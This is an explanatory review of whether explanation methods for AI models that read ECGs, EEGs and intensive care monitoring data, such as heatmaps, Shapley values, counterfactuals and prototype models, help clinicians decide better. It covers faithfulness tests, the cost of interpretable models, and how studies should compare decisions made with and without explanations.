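# Do Model Explanations Improve Clinicians' Decisions? Evidence from ECG, EEG and Intensive Care Monitoring

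## What the models read, what they show, and what is in dispute

AI models can read heart traces (ECG), brain recordings (EEG) and measurements from intensive care monitors. The model returns an output, such as a diagnosis or a warning. Many systems add an explanation, which is anything shown beside the output that is meant to account for it. For a heart trace, this is often a heatmap (or saliency map), which colours the parts of the signal that supposedly drove the output. For a table of measurements, it is more often feature importance, a score for how much each measurement contributed.

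Even a model with a good record is wrong about some patients, and an explanation is supposed to help the clinician recognize which ones. Whether it does is a separate question from whether the model's advice helps. If a hospital installs a model with heatmaps and then misses fewer heart attacks, the advice alone might account for the improvement.

### Three kinds of recording

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through the skin. A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the limbs and chest to record twelve "leads", usually for ten seconds. Each lead shows the same heartbeats from a different angle. A normal beat produces a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a T wave as the lower chambers recover. Clinicians check the rate and rhythm, the shapes of these waves and the intervals between them (Shaulian,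 Zeltser and Makaryus, *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, 2026).

In a patient with chest pain, clinicians look hardest at the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. A rise there in neighbouring leads can mean that a coronary artery is blocked and heart muscle is dying. But Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* that only a fraction of full blockages produce this sign, that other conditions also produce it, and that physicians disagree about when it is present. Riek, Akcakaya and colleagues (2024) estimate in *ECG-SMART-NET* that two thirds of heart attacks from a full blockage, which cardiologists call occlusion myocardial infarctions, are hard to spot by eye on a 12-lead ECG.

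An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The routine recordings in *Outcomes of patients with altered level of consciousness and abnormal electroencephalogram* used 21 electrodes and ran for 20 to 30 minutes. In intensive care, the recording may be continuous because seizures can go on with no outward sign. *Continuous EEG monitoring in ICU* (Kubota, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2018) describes patients whose only symptom is an unexplained loss of awareness and whose seizures only an EEG would detect.

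*GROND*, a paper on automating the reading of such recordings, lists the features a reader has to judge: the type of pattern (discharges that recur at intervals, or a slow continuous rhythm), the side and region of the brain, the rate of repetition, and how the pattern changes over time. Specialists judge these features by eye, and how well they agree depends heavily on the feature.

In intensive care, machines track heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation and breathing rate, while nurses assess pain, agitation and consciousness by hand, as *Potentials and Challenges of Pervasive Sensing in the Intensive Care Unit* describes. Laboratory results add to these data. *Standardized Comparison of Voice-Based Information and Documentation Systems to Established Systems* reports that one patient generates more than 1,000 data points an hour. Clinicians mostly want to see trends,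 such as blood pressure falling while heart rate rises.

Hospital record systems usually keep only one value per measurement every 15, 30 or 60 minutes, so more than 99% of the data from bedside devices is lost, according to *Exploring the clinical relevance of vital signs statistical calculations*. A model that learns from the record therefore has much less data to work with than one connected to the monitor.

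### What appears on the screen

A model's output may be a diagnosis ("atrial fibrillation"), a probability, an alarm or a suggested dose. For example, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that since December 2022 Zhongshan Hospital has used a model that recommends insulin doses for people with diabetes and shows an explanation beside each one.

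A model raises an alarm when the probability it calculates passes a set threshold. In the Swedish emergency department data that Gustafsson and colleagues used, 0.3% of ECGs came from patients with a full blockage. With the threshold set so that 5% of the other ECGs raised a false alarm, the model caught 87% of the blockages, so roughly one alarm in twenty would be real. The share would be higher among patients with chest pain, but clinicians using such alarms would still spend much of their time deciding which ones to reject.

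Older ECG software measures the waves and applies written rules, so a doctor who doubts a result can in principle trace the rule behind it. Deep learning models, which now dominate research, learn from the raw signal and contain no written rules. Developers have two ways to give doctors some view of how a model reaches its output. They can build an interpretable model, in which the steps that produce the output also explain it, or they can use a separate procedure to compute a post hoc explanation afterwards for a model that nobody can interpret directly. Nearly all heatmaps are post hoc explanations.

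Suppose a 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain. On her ECG, the T waves in leads II, III and aVF, which face the lower wall of the heart, look tall and broad. The ST segments in those leads are raised by about half a millimetre, less than the one millimetre in the usual criteria. The model gives a probability of 0.85 for a blocked artery. The trace appears again below that, with a score beside each lead and blue shading that is darkest over the ST segments and T waves of those three leads.

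Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025) describes a display much like this one for PMcardio, the company's commercial ECG reader. Darker blue marks the segments that mattered more to the result. Each lead's score is based on how much the prediction changes when that lead alone is removed.

The doctor now has to decide whether to wake the team that opens blocked arteries. She already suspected the T waves, so it is reassuring that the shading highlights them. But the shading does not show which feature of the T waves affected the model's output, which could have been their height, their width, their relation to the QRS complex, or something she would not recognise.

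### Why signals differ from photographs

Heatmaps come from work on images. If a network labels a photograph "dog", anyone can see whether the heatmap covers the dog. Heatmaps of heart and brain signals are rarely so easy to check.

These signals have many channels. Evidence of a blockage may be spread over several ECG leads, so a heatmap has to show which leads mattered as well as which moments. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) found that most of the methods it examined worked on images but generally failed on signals with many channels. The maps were accurate when time was the only dimension, but not when they had to identify both which channel mattered and when.

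Timing also makes heatmaps hard to interpret. The physicians in Storås, Andersen and colleagues' *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023) expected a heatmap to mark the same part of every heartbeat, since that is how they read an ECG. The heatmaps mostly did not, and the physicians could not connect the coloured areas to any feature they knew. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) points out that if a model responds to how fast something repeats, marking individual moments leaves out the frequency that mattered. On an EEG, for example, discharges once a second differ from discharges twice a second in frequency.

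It takes training to judge whether the shading on an EEG is in a sensible place, and for some outputs no amount of training is enough. Shaulian and colleagues review models that detect a weakly pumping heart from an ECG, which a human reader cannot do, and others that detect high blood potassium, which may leave none of the usual signs on the trace. When clinicians cannot see any sign of the condition themselves, they have nothing to check the heatmap against.

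### The claim as a chain

An explanation improves decisions in the intended way only if it reflects what the model computed, the clinician looks at it and understands it, it separates right advice from wrong, and the decision changes for the better. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) divides the evidence along similar lines, into how well the model predicts, whether its explanations are faithful, and how they affect clinical decisions. It notes that researchers have largely left the effect of ECG heatmaps on clinical decisions unexplored.

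Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually computed, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a clinician. An explanation can have one without the other. In a suspected heart attack, a heatmap that highlights the ST segment is highly plausible, but it does not prove that the model used that segment. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) cites image studies in which some methods produced nearly the same heatmap after researchers scrambled the model's internal weights.

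Explanations can also fail to get clinicians' attention. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* said that an emergency leaves no time to reason about a computer's output. Most did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was accurate.

Separating right advice from wrong is the hardest condition to meet, because even a faithful heatmap that the doctor studies carefully can fail it. Inflammation around the heart also raises the ST segment, and Gustafsson and colleagues report that their model still has trouble with a related inflammation. A model that misclassified such a case as a blocked artery might well be relying on the ST segments, and a faithful heatmap would colour them. The doctor would recognise the raised segments as a classic sign of a heart attack, although the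 advice was wrong.

Clinicians can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). Automation bias is a narrower idea than over-reliance: the clinician follows wrong automated advice although her own judgement, or the evidence in front of her, would have led her to the right decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the concept to aviation research. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes following a wrong recommendation from failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The second error matters here because some displays, apparently including PMcardio's, offer a heatmap only for positive findings, so the clinician may have nothing to inspect when the model misses a heart attack.

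An explanation that makes clinicians more trusting will tend to both reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, so a rise in trust is not evidence of benefit. To help, the explanation has to make them trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A heatmap might also help in another way, for example by drawing a doctor's attention to a lead she had skipped, whether or not the model used it. Only a test of clinicians' decisions would detect this benefit.

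### The positions

Those who see explanations as a safeguard argue that clinicians are responsible for their patients and so need a way to catch the machine's mistakes. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent defence of this view in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They address seven criticisms and partly concede several, accepting that explanations can be wrong, that users misread them, and that there is no agreed measure of a good one. They reply that every technology can fail, and that researchers also misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that statistics should be abandoned. They accept that explanations cannot replace clinical trials, but argue that trials alone will not prevent a loss of human control over systems that can spread through hospitals very quickly.

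Cinà and colleagues' most concrete argument is that if an explanation shows the model treated a patient's laboratory result as harmless, a clinician who finds that result worrying has a specific reason to distrust the output. This is persuasive for a list of named measurements, but they grant that it works less well for images, where a pixel means nothing alone and a highlighted region does not show what the model recognised in it. A point on a heart trace is much closer to a pixel than to a glucose value, so the argument supports ranked measurements in intensive care better than heatmaps on ECGs.

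The opposing view is that explanations create false confidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that a tool that helps a little but may mislead is not harmless, because a convincing heatmap makes clinicians feel they have checked something. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* refers to the "white box paradox", in which people trust incorrect advice because its explanation is persuasive. Some critics go further and ask only for proof that a tool works, as medicine does for drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Cinà and colleagues reply that these tools are less like drugs than like complex devices such as radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because someone has to understand how they fail. That reply is weaker where specialists cannot judge the output either. Gustafsson and colleagues say that humans have limited ability to check a model's reading for blocked arteries,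 and therefore call for randomised trials with outcomes that matter to patients.

A third group expects the effect of explanations to depend on the user, the task and the form of the explanation. Staff interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw more need for explanations when a diagnosis was uncertain than when allocating beds, and more need among junior colleagues. The broadest evidence for this view is a review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Of 13 reviewed studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

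A count like that gives a small effect the same weight as a large one, and the review treated anything labelled as an explanation in the original study as one. Of its 45 studies, 29 used images or video and only four used ECGs. Even so, the review helps to test the safeguard and false-confidence views, which lead to opposite predictions about what happens when the AI is wrong. Jackson and colleagues found evidence for both. In two studies, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the system, as expected on the safeguard view. In three others, clinicians accepted incorrect advice more often with an explanation than without one.

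## How explanations of signal models are computed, and whether they are faithful

A ten-second ECG with twelve leads, each measured 500 times a second, enters a deep learning model as a table of 60,000 numbers. The model turns them into one output, such as the probability of a blocked artery. A heatmap method scores how much each number contributed to that output, and software then colours the trace according to the scores. Methods define contribution in different ways, so two of them can colour the same trace differently for the same model.

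### Scores from gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output f(x) changes when a single measurement xᵢ moves by a tiny amount:

Sᵢ = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Deep learning software already computes gradients during training, so making this map takes very little computation. The map tends to look speckled. A variant named SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the ECG, each with a little random noise added.

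Plain gradients can miss a feature that determines the model's output. Suppose a model's predicted probability of a blocked artery climbs steadily to 0.9 as the ST segment rises from 0 to 1 millimetre, and stays at 0.9 above that. In a patient whose ST segment has risen by 2 millimetres, a tiny change in the segment doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore zero and the map leaves the segment blank, even though the high probability is due entirely to the raised segment.

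Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the slope along a path. The path starts from a baseline x′, often a flat line, and runs straight to the patient's ECG:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 0.9 per millimetre over the first half of the path and zero over the second half. The average slope is therefore 0.45, and multiplying it by the 2-millimetre rise gives 0.9, the full change in the output. Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, use the term completeness for this property, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the patient and the output for the baseline. The drawback is that every score depends on the choice of baseline.

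Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reaches a similar total by working backwards through the network from the output. At each layer, it divides the score among the neurons that contributed to it, so the sum stays roughly constant from the output to the input signal.

Grad-CAM stops earlier, at one of the network's last layers. In a one-dimensional network, each filter slides along the time axis and produces a curve Aₖ(t), which is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each curve by its average gradient over the T time steps, adds the curves together and discards negative values:

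wₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂f / ∂Aₖ(t)

M(t) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(t))

The software then stretches M to the length of the ECG, but M's time axis is coarse. If the network has halved its resolution five times, each value of M covers 32 measurements, or 64 milliseconds, while a whole QRS complex lasts about 80 milliseconds (Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification*). One-dimensional networks also usually mix the leads in their first layer, so M has no lead axis and cannot show which lead mattered. Grad-CAM is nevertheless the most popular method in ECG research, according to *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024).

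### Scores from taking measurements away

In occlusion, the software blanks out part of the signal, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. The method needs no gradients. PMcardio appears to compute its lead scores this way.

The fall does describe the model's behavior, but it can still mislead when parts of the signal overlap. Wagner and colleagues point out that only two of the six limb leads are independent, and the other four are sums and differences of those two. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. A model that relies heavily on lead III might lose very little when only that lead is removed, because the other leads still contain the same information. This overlap affects leads II, III and aVF, which are all limb leads and matter most for the lower wall of the heart.

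Shapley values handle overlap by trying every combination. For measurement i out of n, the score is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of the other measurements, and f(S) is the model's output given the measurements in S and typical values for the rest. Adding the measurements one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the model's output gives the same result.

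A hypothetical intensive care warning model uses heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate as inputs. One patient has a fast pulse, low blood pressure and slightly fast breathing.

| Patient's measurements given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Heart rate | 20% |
| Blood pressure | 30% |
| Breathing rate | 15% |
| Heart rate and blood pressure | 60% |
| Heart rate and breathing rate | 25% |
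| Blood pressure and breathing rate | 35% |
| All three | 65% |

Three measurements can be added in six orders. Heart rate adds 10 percentage points when it comes before blood pressure and 30 when it comes after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so heart rate's Shapley value is the average, 20. Blood pressure adds 20 points when it comes before heart rate and 40 when it comes after, so its value is 30. Breathing rate always adds 5. The three values sum to 55, the difference between the typical patient's 10% and this patient's 65%.

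A bar chart of 30, 20 and 5 does not show that 20 of the 55 points arise only when the fast pulse and the low pressure occur together, a combination that a doctor would recognise as possible shock. The calculation splits those points evenly between the two bars. Arends and colleagues make a similar objection to ECG heatmaps. A raised ST segment in leads V2 and V3 can be harmless alone but alarming beside certain other changes, and a separate score for each point in the signal cannot show that.

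A computer can try all eight combinations of three measurements, but not every combination of 60,000. Programs therefore sample some combinations or approximate the answer with gradients, as the GradientSHAP method does. A "typical" value is also harder to define for one moment of a heartbeat than for a blood pressure.

For EEGs, Ma and Wang adapt integrated gradients to frequency bands. Their baseline is the patient's own recording with one band, such as the alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz), filtered out of one channel. The score then measures how much that band in that channel contributed to the output.

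### Altered signals and stored examples

All of these scores give a location or a ranking. Arends and colleagues propose a scale for explanations from 0 (no explanation) to 5 (an explanation like an expert's) and put heatmaps at level 1. Level 2 explanations show how a change in the ECG would change the model's output. The altered ECG is called a counterfactual.

*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) makes counterfactuals from recorded ECGs. When the model labels a patient's ECG abnormal, the program searches the training data for the most similar ECG that the model correctly labelled normal. It then copies segments of individual leads from the normal ECG into the patient's, looking for the smallest set of swaps that changes the label to "normal". The display shows the altered trace in red beneath the original in black. The program needed an average of 2.93 swaps across 149 abnormal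 ECGs.

A counterfactual does change the model's label, so it is accurate in that respect, but it may still be hard to learn from. Seven clinicians rated these displays and on average found them fairly helpful, but most of the clinicians judged four of the displays misleading. Two of the four were for patients with slow heartbeats, and the altered trace still ran at about 50 beats a minute although the model now labelled it normal. In another, the swaps replaced one conduction fault with a different one. Li and colleagues blame poor recordings and inconsistent labels in the training data. But the slow-heartbeat displays may also accurately reflect a model that draws the line between slow and normal in the wrong place, and a clinician who dismissed them as bad explanations would miss a real defect. The search also returns only one set of swaps, though quite different swaps might have changed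 the label too.

Other programs generate a new ECG instead of cutting and pasting. Arends and colleagues say these programs have begun to produce changes cardiologists recognise, such as a different PR interval (the time from the P wave to the QRS complex), but that their reliability depends on the quality of the generator.

A clinician can also compare the patient's recording with stored examples. Models built for this hold a set of prototypes, which are typically pieces of real training recordings, and compute how similar the new recording is to each one. The output is a weighted sum of those similarities sⱼ:

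f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ

The screen shows the closest prototypes next to the patient's trace. The model is interpretable because it computes its output from the similarities shown, and researchers have built EEG classifiers the same way. However, the network computes the similarity score from learned features, so it can rate two traces as alike for reasons that no reader would notice.

### Four tests of faithfulness

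Researchers use heatmaps because they don't know which parts of a signal drove a model's output, so they have no correct answer to check a heatmap against. Instead, they look for signs that the heatmap does not reflect how the model produced its output. Arends and colleagues looked for four such signs on a large scale.

They took 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients in Utrecht, reduced each one to a single averaged beat, and trained networks to recognise nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation, two kinds of bundle branch block and normal sinus rhythm. For each diagnosis, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights, making 90 in total. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Almost all the ECGs were used for training.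 The heatmaps come from 1,351 ECGs of 250 other patients. Applying 12 explanation methods to all 90 networks produced about 1.5 million maps.

**Agreement between methods.** Arends and colleagues first compared the maps that different methods produced for the same network and ECG. Mathematically similar methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.96 between GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients. Correlations between methods from different families were all low, so a developer's choice of method largely determines what the clinician sees. This low agreement does not show that any of the maps is wrong, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things.

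Results for EEG models are more encouraging, though the question was coarser. Ma and Wang used six explanation methods to find only which channels mattered, averaged over many recordings. For CBraMod, a model trained to detect abnormal EEGs, all the methods except Grad-CAM ranked the same five channels highest.

**Agreement between retrained copies.** Arends and colleagues compared maps across the ten copies of each network, which were trained on the same data and task and differed only in their random start. The mean correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. It was lowest for the hybrid method Guided Grad-CAM (0.29) and highest for SmoothGrad (0.82). Even for sinus rhythm, where few parts of the beat should matter, the average was only 0.57.

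This result could mean that the maps are unreliable, or that they accurately show ten equally good networks relying on different parts of the heartbeat. Arends and colleagues think the second explanation is probably part of the reason. In either case, after a hospital routinely updates its model, the same patient could get the same diagnosis with a noticeably different heatmap.

**Randomising the weights.** If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change substantially when the network's weights are randomised. Arends and colleagues replaced the weights of one atrial fibrillation network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared each new map with the original. For all the methods, correlations dropped within the first three steps, at the same pace as the network's accuracy. Most ended near zero, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation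 (a variant of plain gradients) kept some correlation even after every layer was random.

The heatmaps from those three methods must therefore come partly from the ECG itself or from the network's architecture. This also affects how to interpret SmoothGrad's score of 0.82 between retrained copies, because a heatmap that simply redrew the ECG would agree perfectly across all ten copies and reveal nothing about any of them. This test is the narrowest of the four because it used only one network.

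**Altering the highlighted samples.** If an explanation map highlights the samples a model relies on, altering them should worsen the model's performance. Arends and colleagues replaced the top-scoring 1% of each ECG with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus noise, and repeated this until they had altered 30% of the signal. When they ranked the samples by SmoothGrad, AUROC fell to about 0.50. It fell to about 0.65 with plain gradients, DeepLiftSHAP or the gradient multiplied by the input, and to about 0.75 with most other methods. With Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the networks performed well even without the samples that Grad-CAM scored highest.

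SmoothGrad thus came out best on this test and among the worst on the previous one. The test has its own weakness, because a damaged ECG is unlike anything in the training data, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. Ma and Wang partly correct for this by subtracting the damage that comes from masking parts in random order. They summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve,

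AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [ F(0) − F(k) ]

where F(k) is the average output after masking the k highest-ranked parts, and K is the number of steps. They also masked each EEG channel separately and compared the damage with the channel's rank. For CBraMod with integrated gradients, the rank correlation was about 0.98. For two other models, LaBraM and BIOT, most correlations on hospital recordings were not statistically significant. A method can therefore be faithful for one model and not for another that does the same job.

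Faithfulness may also vary from patient to patient. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) trained a network to detect heartbeats with a dangerously long QT interval (the span from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave). They drew each beat as an image, with colour under the curve to show the risk, and tested the network on people with epilepsy. To score faithfulness, they altered the highlighted regions and measured how far the predicted risk fell. With Guided Backpropagation, the median score was 0.698 for dangerous beats that the network caught and −0.092 for those it missed.

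This gap is a concern because doctors most need a truthful explanation when the network misses a danger. Part of the gap probably comes from the measure itself, because when the network misses a dangerous beat, its predicted risk is already low and has little room to fall. The sample was also small, with 125 dangerous beats from 17 people. Grad-CAM scored almost exactly zero in this study as well.

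### Tall peaks and diagnostic segments

*Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heatmaps from 13 gradient-based methods highlight the places where a cardiologist would look, which none of the tests above checks. The researchers trained four networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of about 21,800 ECGs, to recognise poor blood supply to the heart (ischaemia), delayed conduction between the upper and lower chambers, and the two bundle branch blocks. Following guidelines, two cardiologists marked the part of the beat that doctors should inspect for each condition. The researchers then pooled the heatmaps from all correctly detected cases and calculated coverage, the share of the total score that fell inside the marked part.

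For ischaemia, the marked part is the ST segment, which matters most for that condition. Random scoring would place 38.1% of the total score there, compared with 4.6% for a common version of LRP and 29.0% for integrated gradients. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one condition.

This happens because many methods multiply the gradient by the height of the signal, or by its distance from a baseline. In the 61-year-old woman with chest pain, the ST segments have risen by half a millimetre, or 0.05 millivolts. If a QRS peak in the same lead is 1 millivolt tall and the model is equally sensitive to both, the peak gets a score twenty times as high. For integrated gradients, the correlation between score and signal height was 0.69.

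Looking at one patient, or even one disease, would not reveal this. In right bundle branch block, the guidelines point to the QRS complex, which contains the tallest peaks, and the same version of LRP had a coverage of 97.0%. A developer who checked the method on a few such patients would see the correct part of the ECG highlighted and conclude that the method worked.

To fix this, Gumpfer and colleagues multiply by the sign of the signal (plus or minus one) instead of its height. With that change, LRP's coverage of the ST segment rose from 4.6% to 63.8%. They disclose that the correction is their own, and they tested all the methods in the same way. They also note that coverage measures plausibility, so a map could cover the ST segment perfectly even if the model ignores it. But both figures come from the same network and the same patients, so at least one of the two maps must misrepresent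 what the network did.

Wagner and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion with the same ECG collection. They first trained networks to output the height of one wave in one lead, so a sensible map should highlight that wave. Plain gradients always put the most weight on the correct wave across three waves and two network designs. Integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM tended to favour the QRS complex even when the network was trained to measure a different wave.

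They then used plain gradients on networks that diagnose disease, and averaged the maps over the 100 most confident predictions for each diagnosis. The averaged maps resembled textbook descriptions. For an old heart attack in the lower wall, the maps highlighted the Q waves in the leads where doctors look for it. For a thickened left ventricle, the maps mainly highlighted the tall R peaks in leads V5, V1 and V6, which is close to a standard rule that adds wave heights in V5 and V1.

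A second technique tests whether a network uses a whole diagnostic rule. Wagner and colleagues collected ECGs that satisfied a rule, such as a QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds, and found the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other ECGs. Moving in that direction consistently raised the probability of the matching diagnosis for all three rules they tried, in both network designs. The technique can detect reliance on the width of a wave, which a heatmap cannot show. Wagner and colleagues also used it to find that the networks made some use of the patient's age and sex.

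The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that integrated gradients and LRP tend to highlight tall peaks. Wagner and colleagues' favorable result is for plain gradients averaged over many patients, which cancels out much of the speckle. They say they did not assess whether single maps help a doctor. Plain gradients also did not perform well in every case. The table shows some of Arends and colleagues' results alongside those of Gumpfer and colleagues.

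| Method | Map kept some correlation after full randomisation | AUROC after disturbing the top 30% (lower is better) | Coverage of the ST segment in ischaemia (chance: 38.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | 0.65 | 32.8% |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 0.50 | 36.3% |
| Gradient × input | No | 0.65 | 47.7% |
| DeepLiftSHAP | No | 0.65 | 14.7% |
| Grad-CAM | No | 0.92 | Not tested |

The gradient multiplied by the input has the best record across the three columns, which is a little surprising given its bias towards tall peaks. It still put less than half of its score on the segment that defines the disease. Grad-CAM did badly in four studies of ECGs and EEGs, and its popularity among ECG researchers is hard to justify on this evidence.

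### What a readable model costs

One alternative to post hoc explanations is to build a model that people can read directly. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy is lost by doing this, using more than a million ECGs from a Boston hospital and two million from primary care in Brazil.

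One method trains a network to compress an averaged heartbeat into 80 numbers and rebuild the beat from them. Each number controls a gradual change in the beat's shape, such as a taller T wave, which a reader can see by raising and lowering the number. A linear model then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its explanation is faithful by construction because it shows the weights and the 80 numbers, which are all the model uses to calculate its output. Another model, SCAN, also works in reverse and draws how the typical heartbeat changes with a factor such as age.

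| Model | Error in predicting age (years) | Sex (AUROC) | Death within five years (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, full ten-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Black box, one averaged beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Black box, beat rebuilt from the 80 numbers | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Linear model on the 80 numbers | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

For deaths, the drop from 0.87 to 0.72 means the model ranks the wrong patient as the higher risk in 28 pairs out of 100 instead of 13. The model loses some accuracy when averaging the beats discards the rhythm, and more when compression removes small details, but the largest loss comes from requiring the contributions to simply add up.

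Losing some of this detail may not matter much. Patlatzoglou and colleagues note that black-box models can use signals such as muscle tremor, which may correlate with a patient's risk in one hospital but not in another. Clinicians do not routinely read age, sex or five-year survival from an ECG, and these tasks may depend on the faint patterns that compression removes. Compression might therefore reduce accuracy less for a diagnosis with a clear sign on the trace, though the study does not settle this. The study does show that a hospital choosing a readable model may have to accept more wrong outputs in exchange for faithful explanations.

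### Faithful and plausible at the bedside

Researchers test whether a heatmap is faithful by retraining the network, randomizing its weights, feeding it damaged signals or pooling maps from hundreds of patients. A doctor in the emergency department has only one trace, one output and one map, so she can only check whether the map fits what she knows about hearts, which measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

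Gumpfer and colleagues note that when a map leaves out a region, either the model ignored the region or the method failed to show that the model used it. Suppose the shading on the 61-year-old's ECG had covered the tall QRS peaks and left her ST segments white. A model that relied entirely on the ST segments could produce that picture if the software used a method that favours tall peaks. The doctor might reasonably decide that the model had overlooked the ST segments, and ignore a correct alarm.

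Shading on the ST segments, as in the original display, is no easier to interpret, because a method that tends to colour that part of the beat could produce it whichever part of the signal the model used. The doctor has little reason to suspect a map that matches her own reading. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians often treat such maps as reassurance after the fact and seldom change their management because of them.

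Research on faithfulness is least helpful to doctors when the model is wrong. Gumpfer and colleagues pooled only correct detections, Ma and Wang used only correct and confident ones, and Hutchinson and colleagues scored only beats that really were dangerous. None of the three measured how faithful the maps are for false alarms, the outputs that doctors most need explanations to help them reject.

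## How to measure whether an explanation improves a decision

To find out whether an explanation improves clinicians' decisions, researchers have to give clinicians cases with known answers and compare the decisions they make with and without the explanation. Tests of a heatmap's faithfulness cannot show this. Most experiments that compare decisions are vignette studies, in which clinicians decide about written or on-screen cases rather than patients in their care.

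### Three conditions

A study needs clinicians to make some decisions with no AI, some after seeing only the model's output (the advice-only condition), and some after seeing the output with its explanation. The difference between the first two conditions gives the effect of the advice, and the difference between the last two gives the effect of the explanation.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment about food that used this design. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answer, and some saw the answer with an explanation, which was either a list of ingredients or four similar plates. The AI was wrong about six of the meals.

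Suppose doctors looking for blocked arteries on ECGs are right in 60% of cases on their own, 76.2% with a model's advice alone, and 77.4% with the advice and a heatmap. A study without the advice-only condition would report that "explainable AI" improved accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, although the heatmap contributed only 1.2 of them. If the three figures were 60%, 68.4% and 64.8%, the study would report an improvement of 4.8 points even though the heatmap lowered accuracy by 3.6. Both examples involve the same doctors reacting to the same heatmaps, and only the model's accuracy differs, as the calculation below shows.

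### Wrong advice and real decisions

If the model is right about every case in an experiment, accepting its advice is always correct, so any persuasive display will look helpful. The doctors in the example would improve from 84% to 90%, but no case would test whether they over-rely on the model.

A model that makes a few mistakes may still be too accurate for an experiment on what human judgement adds. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI consistently outperformed the participants. Even a perfectly rational person choosing between the human's answer and the AI's would have scored barely higher than the AI alone, so the experiment had little chance of showing what the participants' judgement could add.

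Researchers often deal with this by picking extra cases that the model gets wrong, which gives them more chances to observe over-reliance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) also used hotel reviews and a model with 86% accuracy, but chose the 16 test reviews so that the model was wrong about half of them. With cases picked this way, participants' overall accuracy no longer predicts how they would do with the model in normal use. Participants may also notice the errors and start to discount the advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people rely too much on very accurate systems and too little on poor ones.

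An easier approach is to ask clinicians whether they find the explanation useful, without measuring their decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 suitable studies that tested explanations on users, and excluded 84 other healthcare papers because they had no user evaluation. Ratings are a poor substitute for decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reports of how much they relied on the AI accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Even a rating that perfectly predicted how often a doctor follows advice would not show whether the advice she followed was right.

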